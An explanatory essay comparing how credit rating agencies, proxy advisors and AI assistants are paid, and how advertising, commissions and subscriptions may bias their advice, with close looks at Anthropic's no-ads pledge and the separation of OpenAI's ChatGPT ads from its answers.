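# Who pays the information intermediary, and what that does to its honesty: credit rating agencies, proxy advisors and AI assistants

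## How rating agencies, proxy advisors and AI assistants are paid

An information intermediary is a firm or system that assesses options for people who cannot easily do so themselves. Credit rating agencies judge whether borrowers are likely to repay their bonds. Proxy advisors recommend how large investors should vote their shares. AI assistants such as ChatGPT have recently begun to do similar work for the general public, who ask them which laptop, insurance policy or accounting package to buy.

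In each of these industries, someone other than the user may pay for the advice. People have long argued about whether this biases advice in finance, and they have recently begun to argue about it in AI. Some think only users should pay. Others would also let advertisers pay, provided that their money doesn't influence the answers. A third group has limited trust in either arrangement and favors legal duties and independent checks.

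### Users, payers and the parties assessed

The user is whoever relies on the advice, such as an investor, a shareholder or someone asking an AI assistant a question. The payer is whoever provides the intermediary's income. The party assessed is the company whose bonds, shares or products the intermediary judges. In finance, this is usually an issuer, a company or public body that sells bonds or shares.

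The payer can also be the user or the party assessed. Someone who subscribes to a bond newsletter is both user and payer. A company that buys a rating of its own bonds is both payer and party assessed, and its interests differ from the user's. Investors rely on the ratings, as Baghai and Becker note in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (2018), but issuers, who gain from high ratings, supply most of the agencies' revenue.

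AI assistants involve two more parties, operators and sponsors. An operator is a business that deploys a provider's AI model as an assistant and writes the model's standing instructions, called the system prompt. Someone who asks a furniture shop's chatbot about mattresses, for example, is using a system that the shop pays for. A sponsor is a company that pays the provider or the operator to have its product shown or sold.

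This matters mainly because users can't easily check the advice, since checking it takes about as much work as doing without it. *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies* (White 2013) starts from the problem that a borrower knows more about its own finances than the lender does. A lender who cannot tell good borrowers from bad will tend to attract the bad ones, which economists call adverse selection. Big banks can employ analysts to narrow the gap, but most small funds and private savers cannot, and it would be wasteful for every bondholder to repeat the same research.

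It is hard to judge a rating or a recommendation by what happens afterwards. A rating is a statement about odds, so a single default among highly rated bonds proves little. Mandel (2020) points out in *Credit Rating Agencies*, a defence of the present system, that an agency's default record doesn't measure much until it covers a whole credit cycle, including both boom and slump. Users of an AI assistant may never find out whether its recommendation was good, since someone who buys the recommended headphones rarely tries the pair that the answer left out. The assistant's answers are also private and vary between users, so they leave no public record like the one for bond ratings.

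### Bond ratings and the switch to issuer-pays

A bond is a loan that the lender can sell. A bond rating is an agency's opinion, expressed in letters, of the prospects for repayment. Standard & Poor's (S&P) ratings run from AAA, for an "extremely strong capacity to meet financial commitments", down through BBB and BB to C, with D for borrowers that have defaulted. S&P's ratings indicate the probability of default, while those of its main rivals, Moody's and Fitch, also reflect how much the lender would lose. The most important division is between investment-grade bonds, rated BBB− or better, and speculative or "junk" bonds, rated BB+ or below.

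Credit rating agencies first made their money by selling ratings to investors, which is called the investor-pays model. In 1909 John Moody published a manual of ratings of American railroad bonds and sold it to investors. Poor's did the same with its ratings in 1916, and Fitch in 1924.

Regulators then gave ratings legal force. They wanted banks to hold safe bonds but had no ready measure of safety, so in 1936 American bank regulators barred banks from buying speculative bonds, as defined by the published rating manuals. Insurance and pension regulators later wrote similar rules. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American securities markets, tied the capital that brokers must hold to the ratings of their bonds. To stop brokers from using flattering ratings from unknown firms, it recognised only certain agencies, at first Moody's, S&P and Fitch. A bond rated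 below the regulatory cutoff now lost a whole class of buyers, whatever those buyers thought of it. White observes that such regulation guaranteed the big agencies an attentive audience.

Moody's began charging corporate issuers in 1970, and S&P did the same in 1974. Under this issuer-pays model, the rated party pays the fee. Accounts of the switch usually begin with the photocopier, which made it cheap to copy rating manuals that were expensive to compile. An investor who wants a single rating can also get it from a friend by telephone. Economists call this free riding: people use a good that others have paid for, so the seller collects only part of its value and produces too little of it. In Cole and Cooley's model in *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* (2023), the investor-pays arrangement is efficient if it can overcome free riding; otherwise, the market supplies too little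 information.

Issuers cannot free-ride in the same way, because a company has no use for a rating of somebody else's bonds. They also had a new reason to pay after the Penn Central railroad collapsed in 1970 and defaulted on its short-term debt, which made investors nervous about borrowers they had assumed were safe. Sound companies wanted to distinguish themselves from weak ones, and White stresses that an accurate rating is useful to good borrowers as well as to lenders. Regulations gave issuers a further reason, since many institutions could not buy a bond without the required rating. It is hard to say how much each of these causes contributed. Photocopying may not fully explain the change, because offices had had photocopiers for a decade by then and other publishers of financial information kept selling to subscribers.

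The new arrangement had advantages. An agency paid by the issuer can publish its ratings, and Mandel argues that this exposes its work to daily scrutiny from investors, journalists and academics. Public ratings also serve people who would never have subscribed. In 2019 American households and nonprofits directly held $937 billion of some $14 trillion in corporate bonds, less than 7 percent. Most households own bonds through mutual funds and life insurers, and public ratings help households and regulators judge what those institutions hold. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, a study of the switch at Moody's and S&P, suggests that a contract with the issuer should also improve the flow of private information to the agency.

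The disadvantage is that an issuer can collect several opinions and buy the most favourable, a practice known as ratings shopping. An agency that wants the business therefore has a reason to be lenient.

In practice, the two models overlap. Investors can look up single ratings on the agencies' websites, but the agencies restrict bulk copying and redistribution, as Oxford Law Blogs' *Making Credit Ratings Data Publicly Available* (2018) describes, so heavy users may still have to pay. Issuers can also pay an agency to learn how a planned merger or share buyback would affect their rating. Moody's earned $2.4 billion from ratings in 2014, according to Baghai and Becker, and its separate analytics division took in $1.1 billion from issuers and investors. When White surveyed the ten agencies with SEC certification in 2013, only Egan-Jones charged investors alone. Kroll and Morningstar had each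 bought an agency that charged investors and were moving towards charging issuers.

### What proxy advisors sell

Shareholders of a public company vote each year on its directors and executive pay, and sometimes on a merger or a challenge to management by other shareholders. Most vote by proxy, without attending the meeting. A fund with shares in thousands of companies must decide how to cast a very large number of votes. American public companies alone have about 40,000 directors, according to a count cited in Larcker and Tayan's *Seven Questions about Proxy Advisors*.

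Proxy advisors study the proposals and sell voting recommendations to institutional investors, such as mutual funds and pension funds. Larcker and Tayan call the industry essentially a duopoly of Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis. Its core business is investor-pays, meaning that the investors who use the recommendations also pay for them.

It is less clear why investors buy the advice. They may find it good value, since one firm can read the documents once for hundreds of clients. Some may use it only to pick out the votes that need a closer look. But Larcker and Tayan also say that SEC rules oblige institutional investors to vote on every matter and to publish their votes. An investor in that position might buy recommendations as the cheapest way to comply, without caring much whether they are right. Larcker and Tayan cite a count of 114 institutions, together managing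 $5 trillion, whose votes matched ISS's recommendations at least 99.5 percent of the time.

Some proxy advisors also take consulting fees from the companies whose governance they assess. Like a bond issuer, such a company pays the firm that assesses it, although investors pay the advisor too. Outsiders have little chance of finding out whether the fees influence recommendations, because ISS's recommendations are no longer in the databases that academics used to study them.

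### How AI assistants earn their money

AI assistants have four main sources of income. Users pay for subscriptions. Businesses pay for staff accounts, or for access to the underlying model to build products on. Advertisers pay for space near the answers, and merchants may pay a commission when a user buys something. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, lists all of these except commissions as parts of its business in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and put its advertising income at an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August.

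*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) provides the fullest comparison, based on the companies' public statements as of May 2026. The table below starts from that comparison and adds later changes at OpenAI and Google. A dash means that Qiu and Mei document no such income.

| Assistant | Subscriptions | Business contracts | Advertisements | Purchase commissions | Advertising and commerce as of |
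|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the Free and Go tiers, in 89 countries | Merchant fee on Instant Checkout, scaled back in March 2026; none on ChatGPT Wallet at launch | November 2026 |
| AI Overviews and AI Mode (Google Search) | Free to use | — | Yes, around and sometimes within the results | — | October 2026 |
| Gemini app (Google) | Yes | Yes | Planned | — | December 2026 |
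| Copilot (Microsoft) | Yes | Yes | Yes, below the answer | Offers checkout; no commission documented | May 2026 |
| Meta AI | — | — | No paid placement disclosed in chats; chats may shape ads elsewhere on Meta's services | — | May 2026 |
| Perplexity | Yes | Yes | Advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products | Offers checkout; no commission documented | May 2026 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Yes | Yes | None, by public pledge | — | May 2026 |

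Advertising in AI assistants is changing quickly. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, and its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) lists Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Education as plans without ads. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that in the same month Google extended ads in AI Mode, its conversational form of search, to ten more countries and began showing them on follow-up questions in the United States. In December, Google was still recruiting an engineering director to build advertising for Gemini, a separate app, according to *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026).

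Commissions have started less smoothly. When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in September 2025, it planned to charge merchants a small fee on each purchase, according to Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT* (2025). Six months later it found the first version too inflexible and let merchants use their own checkouts, though its documentation still offered the feature to approved partners, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping on discovery*. In November 2026 the company tried a different approach. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a way for AI agents to pay on a user's behalf, available at first to American subscribers to the Pro plan. OpenAI initially takes no cut of these purchases, according to Owen's *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue* (2026), an explainer based on CNBC's reporting.

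A company that charges users for an assistant may also earn money from advertisers. Subscribers to ChatGPT's Go tier pay a monthly fee and can still see ads. Meta can profit from a conversation that contains no ads, because what people tell its assistant may help it choose the ads they see on its other services. When a business pays for an assistant, we need to know what the business wants before we can judge whose interests the assistant serves. A law firm that buys one for its lawyers wants good answers, while a shop that puts one on its website wants sales.

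A bond issuer buys the assessment itself, while an advertiser on ChatGPT or Copilot buys a labelled space beside the answer, so the comparison with ratings is loose in this respect. Qiu and Mei know of no publicly documented system that auctions places inside the generated text. A commission is more like the issuer's fee, and may influence the provider more strongly, since the provider collects it only if the user buys.

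### When deliberate bias pays

A simple condition helps to keep the arguments in order. It is a simplification, and it covers only bias that somebody chooses. Let c be the extra income from biased advice, p the chance of getting caught, V the future business that the intermediary then loses, and L the legal penalty. Deliberate bias does not pay when

c ≤ p(V + L).

In an invented example, an intermediary can earn an extra $20 by slanting its advice. It has a 10 percent chance of getting caught, in which case it would lose $150 of future business but face no legal penalty. The expected loss is 0.1 × $150 = $15, so slanting the advice is profitable. If better monitoring raises the chance of detection to 20 percent, the expected loss doubles to $30 and honesty becomes more profitable. With detection still at 10 percent, a $60 penalty would raise the expected loss to 0.1 × ($150 + $60) = $21,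 making honesty more profitable by only a dollar.

The three camps focus on different terms. Those who want users alone to pay are trying to shrink c by removing the party that would pay for a slant. This may also raise V a little, since a user who leaves stops paying for a subscription. Defenders of separate advertising also try to shrink c. If an ad earns the same whatever the answer recommends, the provider gains nothing by slanting the answer. Legal duties raise L, and audits and inspections raise p.

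Mandel's defence of the rating agencies takes c as given and relies on p and V. The agencies publish their methods and ratings, so anyone can look for lapses. In a slump, investigators review decisions made during the boom, and an agency that cut corners stands to lose its reputation and the business that depends on it.

How far we can rely on V depends on whether users can leave. An investor whose regulator requires a rating from a recognised agency may have to keep using ratings it no longer trusts, and a fund unhappy with one large proxy advisor has, in practice, only one other to turn to. White would make leaving easier by reducing the role of ratings in regulation, so that the big agencies had to compete with other advisers for investors' attention.

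The condition leaves out time. The firm gets the extra income now but may not lose business until years later. If the $150 loss comes five years later and the firm discounts the future at 10 percent a year, the loss is worth about $93 today. Even with a 20 percent chance of detection, the expected loss is then only about $19, and bias is profitable again. The condition also leaves out differences of interest within the firm. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's fees may have left before the loss comes.

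The largest omission is bias that nobody intends. An analyst who has dealt with the same client for years may come to see its prospects much as the client does. A company that tunes its assistant on what users click or buy may teach it to sell without anyone having decided that it should. Recommendations can also be biased when the provider earns nothing from the bias. Qiu and Mei cite work in which AI shopping agents favoured products because of their position on the page, and in which sellers gained market share by rewriting their product descriptions. In these cases c is zero, so the condition wrongly predicts honest advice.

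For this reason Qiu and Mei define commercial influence without reference to motive, as the probability that a system recommends a product with a commercial intervention minus the probability that it does so without one. Outside researchers can make that comparison for a rewritten product description, because they can write both versions themselves. To test a change inside the provider's own system, they would usually need the provider's help.

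## The case for payment by users alone

If outsiders can't easily test an assistant for commercial bias, one answer is to refuse money from anyone who would pay for that bias. People who think only users should pay expect an adviser to end up serving whoever pays it, however good its intentions were at the start. John Moody's customers in 1909 were investors, so he had little to gain from overrating a railroad. By the same reasoning, an assistant funded by subscriptions should have little reason to recommend a company's headphones more highly than they deserve.

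### Brin and Page on search engines

The founders of Google made an early version of this argument as doctoral students at Stanford. Their paper, *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998), describes a prototype search engine and discusses advertising in an appendix. When they searched the prototype for "cellular phone", the first result was a study of how phone calls distract drivers. Their ranking method, PageRank, estimates a page's importance from the links to it, and it had rated the study highly. Brin and Page thought that a search engine that ran phone companies' ads would have trouble justifying that result to those companies. They expected advertising-funded search engines to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers".

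They also thought competition would correct only the crudest bias. The search engine OpenText had reportedly sold companies the top places in its results, which caused an uproar, and it did not survive as a search engine. But a search engine could instead add a little to the scores of friendly companies and subtract a little from those of their competitors. Brin and Page expected the market to tolerate this, because even experts find it hard to judge the quality of search results. In the condition for deliberate bias, the chance of detection p is high when a search engine openly sells the top place and close to zero when it adjusts the scores.

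Brin and Page's other example is less convincing as evidence of bias. When they searched for a large airline by name, a major search engine failed to return the airline's homepage, and the airline had bought an expensive ad tied to that search. The search engine may simply have been bad, since they also report that most commercial search engines of the time returned nothing from the White House's website for "bill clinton". Still, the search company had a reason not to fix the airline search, because doing so might have lost it an advertiser. Brin and Page also argued that people need fewer ads when search works well, though some advertisers will always pay to win customers from a rival or to announce something new.

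Brin and Page support the part of the user-pays case that would exclude advertisers, but they leave open who should pay instead. They wanted a competitive search engine that was transparent and "in the academic realm", and their own project ran on grants from bodies such as the National Science Foundation.

Google then adopted the business model its founders had criticised. In *For What It's Worth* (2007), the journalist John Battelle explains that the growing number of ads in Google's results had led him to reread the appendix. Google now runs one of the largest advertising businesses in the world (Rijo, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, 2026). This suggests that a founder's understanding of the danger is a poor safeguard when the company needs income, though it doesn't prove that Google's results favour advertisers.

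### Anthropic's promise to keep Claude free of ads

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has promised not to take advertisers' money. In *Claude is a space to think*, published on February 4, 2026, the company ruled out sponsored links beside conversations, advertiser influence on Claude's answers, and product placements that users have not asked for. The ban on sponsored links covers even clearly labelled ads of the kind that ChatGPT shows.

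The promise leaves room for shopping, and Anthropic wants Claude to be able to handle purchases and bookings from start to finish, provided the user starts the process and not an advertiser. Anthropic doesn't say whether it would charge merchants a commission, which could give it a stake in what the user buys. It also doesn't discuss assistants that other businesses build on its models. It concedes that ads users choose to see might avoid some of its objections, but it has decided against those too. It promises to be open about its reasons if it needs to "revisit this approach".

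As far as public documents show, the promise still stood at the start of December 2026. Anthropic applied in October to sell shares to the public for the first time. Its filing reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, from metered use of its models and from subscriptions, and Rijo found no sign of an advertising plan in it. Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad*, a trade-press article published after the filing, also reports that the company still rules out ads in Claude, but suggests that the share sale and the company's financial commitments could test that position. Those commitments include at least $269 billion for computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

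New shareholders may want Anthropic to use every source of income it can, but the company's legal form gives its directors some room to refuse. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must balance stockholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects and with a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors could cite that purpose to defend an ad-free Claude, but it doesn't require them to keep Claude ad-free.

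### How advertising income could change the answers

Advertising could bias an assistant even if nobody intends it to. A company that sells ads will usually set targets for ad income, and its product teams will then choose between versions of the assistant partly by how well each meets them. Anthropic gives this as a reason to refuse even ads kept separate from the assistant's answers. It argues that advertising incentives have tended to grow once companies build them into revenue targets and product development, and that once-clear boundaries have blurred.

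An invented example shows how small changes could add up. Suppose a company makes fifty changes to its assistant in a year. Each raises advertising income by 1 percent and makes the answers 0.2 percent less useful, too little for the company's tests to detect. By the end of the year, advertising income has risen by 64 percent and usefulness has fallen by almost 10 percent, although nobody knowingly approved a harmful change. Real changes might well improve both, but a company that checks each change only in isolation could miss a slow decline.

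Keeping ads apart from the answer weakens this pressure without removing it. Advertisers on ChatGPT can pay each time an ad appears or is clicked, according to Qiu and Mei. The company can therefore earn more when people talk for longer or about things they might buy, even if it earns the same whichever product the answer recommends. Anthropic points out that the most useful conversation may be a short one. It also gives the example of a user who has trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look into causes such as stress and habits, while one with ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell.

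Training adds a difficulty that Brin and Page did not face with their ranking formula. Anthropic says that its understanding of how the goals set in training turn into specific behaviour is still developing, and warns that a system built around ads could therefore have unpredictable results. A company that trained its model to increase purchases, for example, might struggle to tell whether the model had learned to compare products better or to bring up problems that a product could solve.

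Users see only the finished answer, so they are less able than the company to tell whether advertising has influenced it. Qiu and Mei observe that people cannot discount an influence they cannot perceive, and that the effects may build up over many conversations. In their view, a company that cannot characterise the commercial influence in its own system must either reject advertising entirely or accept a risk to its reputation. Refusing ads is therefore a reasonable precaution for a company that doubts it can measure their effects.

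Conversations also reveal more than search queries do. Someone who tells an assistant about back pain, a recent divorce and a small new flat reveals much more about how to sell them a mattress than someone who types "mattress" into a search engine. Anthropic's analysis of Claude conversations found that an appreciable share were sensitive or deeply personal. Microsoft's Copilot already chooses ads using the whole conversation in a session, and personalised ads in ChatGPT may draw on past chats. The better a company can match its persuasion to the person, the more an advertiser should be willing to pay for influence, which raises c, the extra income from biased advice.

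This argument explains the incentives well, but it doesn't show how large the resulting bias would be. It also applies to subscriptions. Payment by users removes the advertiser's reason for bias, but a subscription business still has targets for renewals and upgrades, and could tune its assistant to please users instead of informing them. Anthropic therefore overstates its case when it writes that Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer".

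### Perplexity's withdrawal from advertising

The AI search company Perplexity introduced labelled ads in 2024 and maintained that they did not influence its answers, according to Knobloch in *Fear of losing trust*. It began to phase them out in late 2025, and in February 2026 its executives told the Financial Times that they had no plans to pursue advertising further.

Perplexity's executives gave trust as their reason for pulling ads. PYMNTS's *Perplexity Pulling Sponsored Answers From AI Platform* quotes one as saying that a user "needs to believe this is the best possible answer". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Perplexity Rolls Back AI Ads to Prioritize User Experience* includes a similar comment, that with ads a user "would just start doubting everything". These are claims about what users believe, and Perplexity did not say that ads had changed its answers. If the executives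 are right, ads can reduce users' confidence even when the answers stay honest. In an Ipsos poll cited by the research firm EMARKETER, 63 percent of American adults said that ads in AI search results made them trust the results less, and fewer than a quarter said the opposite. But people who say this in a survey may still use the service.

Perplexity had also struggled to make money from ads. According to EMARKETER, the executive Perplexity hired in late 2024 to run advertising left within nine months, and the company stopped accepting new advertisers in October 2025. Most of its revenue came from subscriptions, which cost between $20 and $200 a month according to The Decoder's *Perplexity pulls advertising from its search engine*. Its withdrawal from a business that was going badly is weak evidence of what it would have done with a profitable one. The executive who spoke of users' doubts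 also said that advertising was not worth focusing on "right now", which does not rule out a return to it.

### People who cannot pay

The main objection to payment by users is that it excludes people who can't afford an honest assistant, and they may have the most to lose from a bad loan or insurance policy. When OpenAI announced ads for ChatGPT's Free and Go plans, it said the ads would bring the technology to more people, according to Neowin's *Anthropic commits to no-ads policy for Claude AI*.

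Defenders of payment by users reply that a company can offer a limited free service without ads. Anthropic, for example, has a free version of Claude and says it invests in its smaller models to keep that version good. It gives nonprofits a large discount and has brought tools and training to educators in more than 60 countries. It may also consider cheaper subscriptions and regional prices where it sees demand.

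Someone still has to cover the cost of free use. Anthropic earns its revenue from business contracts and paid subscriptions, and EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* describes its models as "enterprise-first", meaning aimed mainly at businesses. A student on the free plan therefore depends on what companies spend, so users alone do not pay. The principle behind the argument still holds if it is narrowed to say that no one with a stake in what the assistant recommends to that student should pay for the service. A company that buys Claude for its own staff usually has no such stake.

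Cross-subsidy has weaknesses. If a company sets its targets according to where its income comes from, one that earns most of its money from businesses will build mainly for them, and its free users may get a slower or more limited service. Free use also depends on customers or investors continuing to cover the cost. By Rijo's figures, Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 but an operating loss of $693 million over the first half. The same arrangement might not support a free service on the scale of ChatGPT, which has a much larger consumer audience than Claude.

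Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. It focuses on businesses and has comparatively few consumers to show ads to, so it gives up less by refusing ads than OpenAI would. It has also used the refusal to attract customers. According to Axios' *Anthropic pledges ad-free Claude, with a Super Bowl shot at ChatGPT* (2026), the company launched its promise alongside a Super Bowl commercial aimed at rivals that put ads in their chatbots. Anthropic's example is therefore weak evidence that a company with a mass consumer audience could afford the same choice, though this doesn't make the argument wrong. The publicity may help hold Anthropic to its word, since customers who came to Claude to avoid ads would have good reason to leave if it introduced them.

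## The case for advertising kept separate from the answer

Refusing ads costs a company with a very large free audience more than it costs Anthropic. Defenders of advertising think such a company can take the money safely, because a payer can bias advice only by influencing how it is produced. A newspaper can sell an ad to a car maker and still publish a bad review of the car, as long as the reviewer doesn't report to the people who sell ads. The newspaper also has a reason to protect the reviewer's independence. If readers stop trusting the reviews and cancel their subscriptions, the newspaper has a smaller audience to offer the car maker.

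Separation is meant to shrink c in the condition for deliberate bias, and reputation is meant to keep V, the future business at stake, large. The argument depends on users who would leave if they discovered a slant, not on the company being unusually principled.

### OpenAI's promises

OpenAI announced its plan for ads on January 16, 2026, along with the principles it would follow. The central one, which it calls answer independence, is a promise that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI also promises in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) to label ads, separate them from answers and keep conversations private from advertisers. It says that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, which responds to the worry that ads reward longer conversations. It also promises always to offer a way to avoid ads, including an ad-free paid plan.

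OpenAI's ad test began in the United States on February 9, for logged-in adults on the Free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. Ads appear below the answer. According to OpenAI, people who dislike ads can pay for Plus or Pro, or stay on the Free plan and turn ads off in exchange for fewer daily messages. OpenAI shows no ads to users it believes are under 18, and it bars ads near sensitive topics such as health and politics. If that rule works, no ad should appear in a conversation about trouble sleeping, the example Anthropic uses.

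Asad Awan, an OpenAI executive, described the separation in more detail on launch day, in the OpenAI Podcast episode *The Thinking Behind Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The model that writes the answer isn't told whether an ad is on the screen, and it can't usefully answer questions about the ad unless the user first presses a button that passes the ad to it. Without that information, the model can't slant that answer towards the ad. A company could still train a model to favour its advertisers in general, but Awan says the separation extends to training as well.

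Awan also said that OpenAI settles internal disputes by putting user trust first, then value to the user, then value to the advertiser, then revenue. To illustrate the priority on trust, he described an ad that someone likes, clicks on and buys from, but that leaves them wondering whether their phone's microphone was listening. By OpenAI's ranking, that ad fails even though the buyer and the seller both got what they wanted.

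### Paying for free access

OpenAI's main reason for running ads is that they help pay for people who can't or won't subscribe. Awan thinks the realistic alternative is a free service that stops after about five questions, and he calls it "elitist" to let ability to pay decide who can use AI. For someone with no money to spare, the choice may well be between an assistant with ads and one they can hardly use. Anyone arguing against ads has to show that the harm to that person's advice would outweigh the benefit of the extra use.

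The business grew quickly. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads finally leave the US*, OpenAI first charged $60 per thousand showings and required advertisers to commit at least $200,000, which kept out small firms. By March 26 its ad revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million. In May the company began letting businesses buy ads themselves and bid for clicks, according to its *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026). It announced the $1 billion annual rate on August 31, and its counts of more than 100,000 advertisers and 89 countries date from October 21.

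An annual rate projects a recent period's income over a full year, so OpenAI had not earned $1 billion from ads by August. The difference between the rate and actual income has already caused confusion. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) cites a report that the American pilot took in over $100 million in six weeks, but a business with an annual rate of $100 million earns only about $12 million in six weeks.

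Advertising still brought in only roughly 2.5 percent of OpenAI's revenue at the time of the August announcement, when the company was on course for a total of more than $40 billion a year, according to SiliconANGLE. The October counts of advertisers and countries are seven weeks newer than either revenue figure, so dividing revenue by those counts would mislead. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* puts the number of advertisers in late August at only 20,000.

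This small share strengthens the argument from reputation. If a scandal over slanted answers cost OpenAI more than about 2.6 percent of its other revenue, the company would lose more than its whole ad business brought in. But customers who never see an ad, such as a software firm that rents OpenAI's models for its own product, might not care about the scandal.

The same figures weaken the argument from access, at least for now. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August, so ads were bringing in about $1 a year for each of them. Some of those users were paying subscribers and many lived in countries without ads, so the figure for a free user in the United States must have been higher. But OpenAI's computing cost an estimated $9 billion or more in 2025, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Ads were covering a modest part of the cost of free access in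 August, and other income or investors' money had to cover the rest.

### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

OpenAI published a technical account of its ad system in October 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarises the account. The system works in five main steps.

1. **Reading the conversation.** The system turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Texts about similar things get similar numbers. If the user allows it, the system also draws on information from elsewhere in their ChatGPT account.
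2. **Retrieving candidates.** An index finds ads whose numbers lie close to those of the conversation. The search is approximate, which makes it much faster than comparing the conversation with every ad.
3. **Nomination.** A language model trained for the purpose interprets the chat and puts forward candidates. It can follow what someone wants over several messages, as Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, notes. Someone who asks about tents and later mentions two small children might therefore see a family tent. Filters then remove ads that break a policy, fall outside the advertiser's chosen audience or exceed its budget.
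4. **Auction.** A separate tool, and not the language model, picks the winner and sets the price.
5. **Display.** A last check can drop an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late. Another model writes a neutral introduction, and the ad appears below the answer.

Advertisers can influence which conversations their ads are matched to by writing "context hints", which describe conversations where their product might be relevant. These hints don't guarantee a place, according to OpenAI's help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*. The ad system runs on different models and code from the system that writes answers, so ChatGPT can reply on time even when the ad system fails. This is good evidence that an answer doesn't depend on the ad system while ChatGPT is writing it. It is weaker evidence about what shaped the model beforehand, which outsiders would need other ways to check.

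The help page describes the auction as "relevance-weighted", meaning that an ad's fit counts as well as its bid, and "second-price", meaning that the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. OpenAI gives no formula there, but in the simplest version an ad's score is its bid multiplied by its relevance.

Suppose that advertiser A bids $5 per click and its ad has a relevance of 0.4, while advertiser B bids $3 and its ad has a relevance of 0.8. A scores 5 × 0.4 = 2.0 and B scores 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, so B wins despite the lower bid. B then pays

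2.0 / 0.8 = $2.50 per click,

which is the lowest bid that would have matched A's score. Raising its bid to $4 would not change what B pays, and cutting it below $2.50 would lose the auction. An advertiser in this position does best to bid what a click is really worth to it.

The example also shows why the auction might give OpenAI little reason to slant an answer towards the winner. If relevance is the chance of a click, OpenAI can expect 0.8 × $2.50 = $2.00 each time it shows B's ad. Suppose the answer praises B's product, which raises the chance of a click to 0.9, and the auction takes this into account. B's price then falls to 2.0 / 0.9, or about $2.22, and OpenAI can still expect only $2.00, because its income depends on the runner-up's score.

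This result would not hold if B had no rival and paid a fixed minimum price per click, because more clicks would then earn OpenAI more money. OpenAI would also gain if an answer made both ads more tempting, or if it steered the conversation towards topics on which more advertisers bid. So the auction weakens OpenAI's reason to favour one company's product, but leaves a reason to make conversations more commercial.

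Charging for clicks also gives OpenAI less incentive to push a sale than a commission would. In some campaigns that aim for sales, OpenAI looks for users who are likely to buy but charges only for clicks.

### The same defence of bond ratings

People who defend issuer-paid credit ratings make a similar case. Mandel points to agency rules that separate sales from analysis, so that the issuer has no direct contact with the people who rate its bond. He puts more weight on reputation. An issuer pays for a rating because investors will believe it, and would stop paying an agency whose independence investors no longer trusted. Issuer-pays can also be defended on access, because published ratings are free to all investors.

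Separate advertising creates less temptation to distort the assessment than issuer-paid ratings do, because the advertiser buys only the space below the answer. But advertisers are also slower to react when users lose trust. An issuer needs investors to believe its rating, while an advertiser needs people to look at the ad, and someone who half trusts ChatGPT may still click on an ad for hiking boots. Distrust would have to drive users away before OpenAI lost much advertising revenue.

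The case for public access differs too. Once an agency has published a rating, one more reader costs it almost nothing, whereas each new answer costs OpenAI money. OpenAI can also prevent free riding by turning away anyone who hasn't paid. A rating agency may need issuers to have a business at all, but OpenAI doesn't need advertisers for that. It needs them if it chooses to serve a very large number of people who pay nothing.

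Free access also exposes ChatGPT's private answers to much less scrutiny than it does published ratings. Judging how well reputation has restrained the rating agencies, even with that scrutiny, requires evidence on their ratings.

### Promises that OpenAI can revise

Critics object that OpenAI wrote these promises and can rewrite them. Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, thought the first ads looked "harmless enough", much like Google's early ones, but expected them to grow into something far more aggressive. He pointed to a sentence in the launch announcement in which OpenAI says its program will come to "support additional formats, objectives and buying models" and promises "new ways for businesses to interact with consumers". He took this wording to leave OpenAI a great deal of room to change its ads.

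OpenAI has used that freedom. In September 2026 it began testing Sponsored Agents, which let people who click on an ad chat with a business-sponsored agent, according to *Reimagining advertising with AI*. In October it introduced a visual ad format that can appear while ChatGPT generates an image, as *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) shows. It has also signed deals that let advertisers bid through two outside companies' software, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*, although OpenAI's system still controls the ads.

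None of this breaks the promise of answer independence, because a Sponsored Agent appears only after a click and its replies are not ChatGPT's answers. But a user who clicks through to a mattress company's agent gets advice that the seller pays for, without leaving the app. The promise could therefore cover a smaller share of what people read in the app, even if OpenAI never changes its wording.

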